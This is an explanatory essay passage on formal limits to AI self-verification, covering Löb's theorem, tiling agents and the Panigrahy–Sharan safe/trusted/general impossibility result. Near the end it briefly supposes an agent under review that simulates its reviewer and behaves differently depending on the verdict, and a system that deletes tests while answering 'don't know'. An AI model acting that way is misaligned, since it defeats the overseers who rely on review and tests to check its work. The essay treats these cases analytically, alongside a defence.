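Another limit applies to AI systems that build other AI systems. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. The system designs a more capable successor that follows the same rule, and it tries to prove in advance that everything the successor does will be safe.

1. The successor takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
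2. The designer must therefore show, within T, that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.
4. Let P be "this action is safe". If the designer can complete step 2 for every action, T proves that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

So a trustworthy T can't complete step 2 for all actions. The designer can still check any particular proof the successor presents, but it can't approve all future proofs in advance.

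The theorem has a short derivation. Write □P for "T proves P". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the assumptions: if T proves P, it also proves □P; T can prove that □(P → Q) and □P together give □Q; and T can prove that □P implies □□P. Gödel's methods also supply a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L → P". Then:

1. Since L implies (□L → P), T proves that □L implies (□□L → □P).
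2. □L also implies □□L, so □L implies □P.
3. Suppose T proves □P → P. Then □L implies P.
4. The statement "□L implies P" is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It therefore also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

One way around the problem is to give the designer a stronger system, such as T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. The designer can then trust a successor that uses T. But each successor must use a weaker system than its designer, so if the first designer starts ten levels up, the levels run out after ten generations.

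In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what they called tiling agents, which can keep approving successors of the same kind. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from their work. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next with a proof, and proving power never falls below a chosen level instead of steadily declining.

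Other answers change the assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid this.

A simpler option is to restrict which parts of its code a system may rewrite. In the dam example, the designer then doesn't have to prove that all of a successor's reasoning is sound, only that every action passes a fixed arithmetic check and that the check keeps the water below 10 metres. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent either proof.

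The problem also matters only for systems that act on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributed AI's recent success to statistical learning and argued that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than the statistical assumptions behind them. Today's language models also rely on statistical learning, even when they write proofs for purposes other than choosing actions. Löb's theorem applies to ordinary verification too, since Lean cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and engineers trust it for other reasons.

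### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

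Suppose a system A always finishes and gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. A program G runs A on the question "does G always finish?" G then loops forever if A answers yes, and stops if A gives any other answer.

1. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false.
2. So A gives some other answer, and G stops.
3. People who assume that A is safe can follow these two steps, so they have a short proof that G stops.
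4. A can never give that answer, so it is not an AGI.

The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or may not finish. In a related result, for any time limit, there is a program that A cannot tell will halt within the limit or not without using almost all of that time, although people who trust A can answer the question in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a looser definition of safety that lets a system's stated probabilities be off by as much as 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system can only decline to answer.

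The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on a definition of AGI that disqualifies a system for missing a single problem. A person would fail the same test. For example, a program could ask Alice whether it will stop, then loop forever if she says yes and stop otherwise. If Alice never makes false claims, everybody else can work out that the program stops, but she can't truthfully say so. We wouldn't conclude that Alice lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all three properties together, and that they are not arguing that people are superior to AI.

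The definition of trust also matters because people solve the problem by assuming that A is safe. If A used the same assumption to answer yes, G would loop and the assumption would be false. A second system could use the assumption without contradiction, but another program would then defeat that system.

The result has some practical relevance, because real programs can call AI models. An agent whose code is under review might run a copy of the reviewing model and behave differently depending on the verdict. Moser and colleagues show that a time limit prevents this. If the reviewer simulates each agent for a fixed number of steps, its own run takes longer than that, so an agent that runs the whole reviewer cannot finish within the limit.

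The theorem has little to do with alignment, because "safe" here means only that a system makes no false claims. A system that gave true and complete instructions for building a weapon would count as safe, and so would one that answered "don't know" to every question while it deleted the tests.
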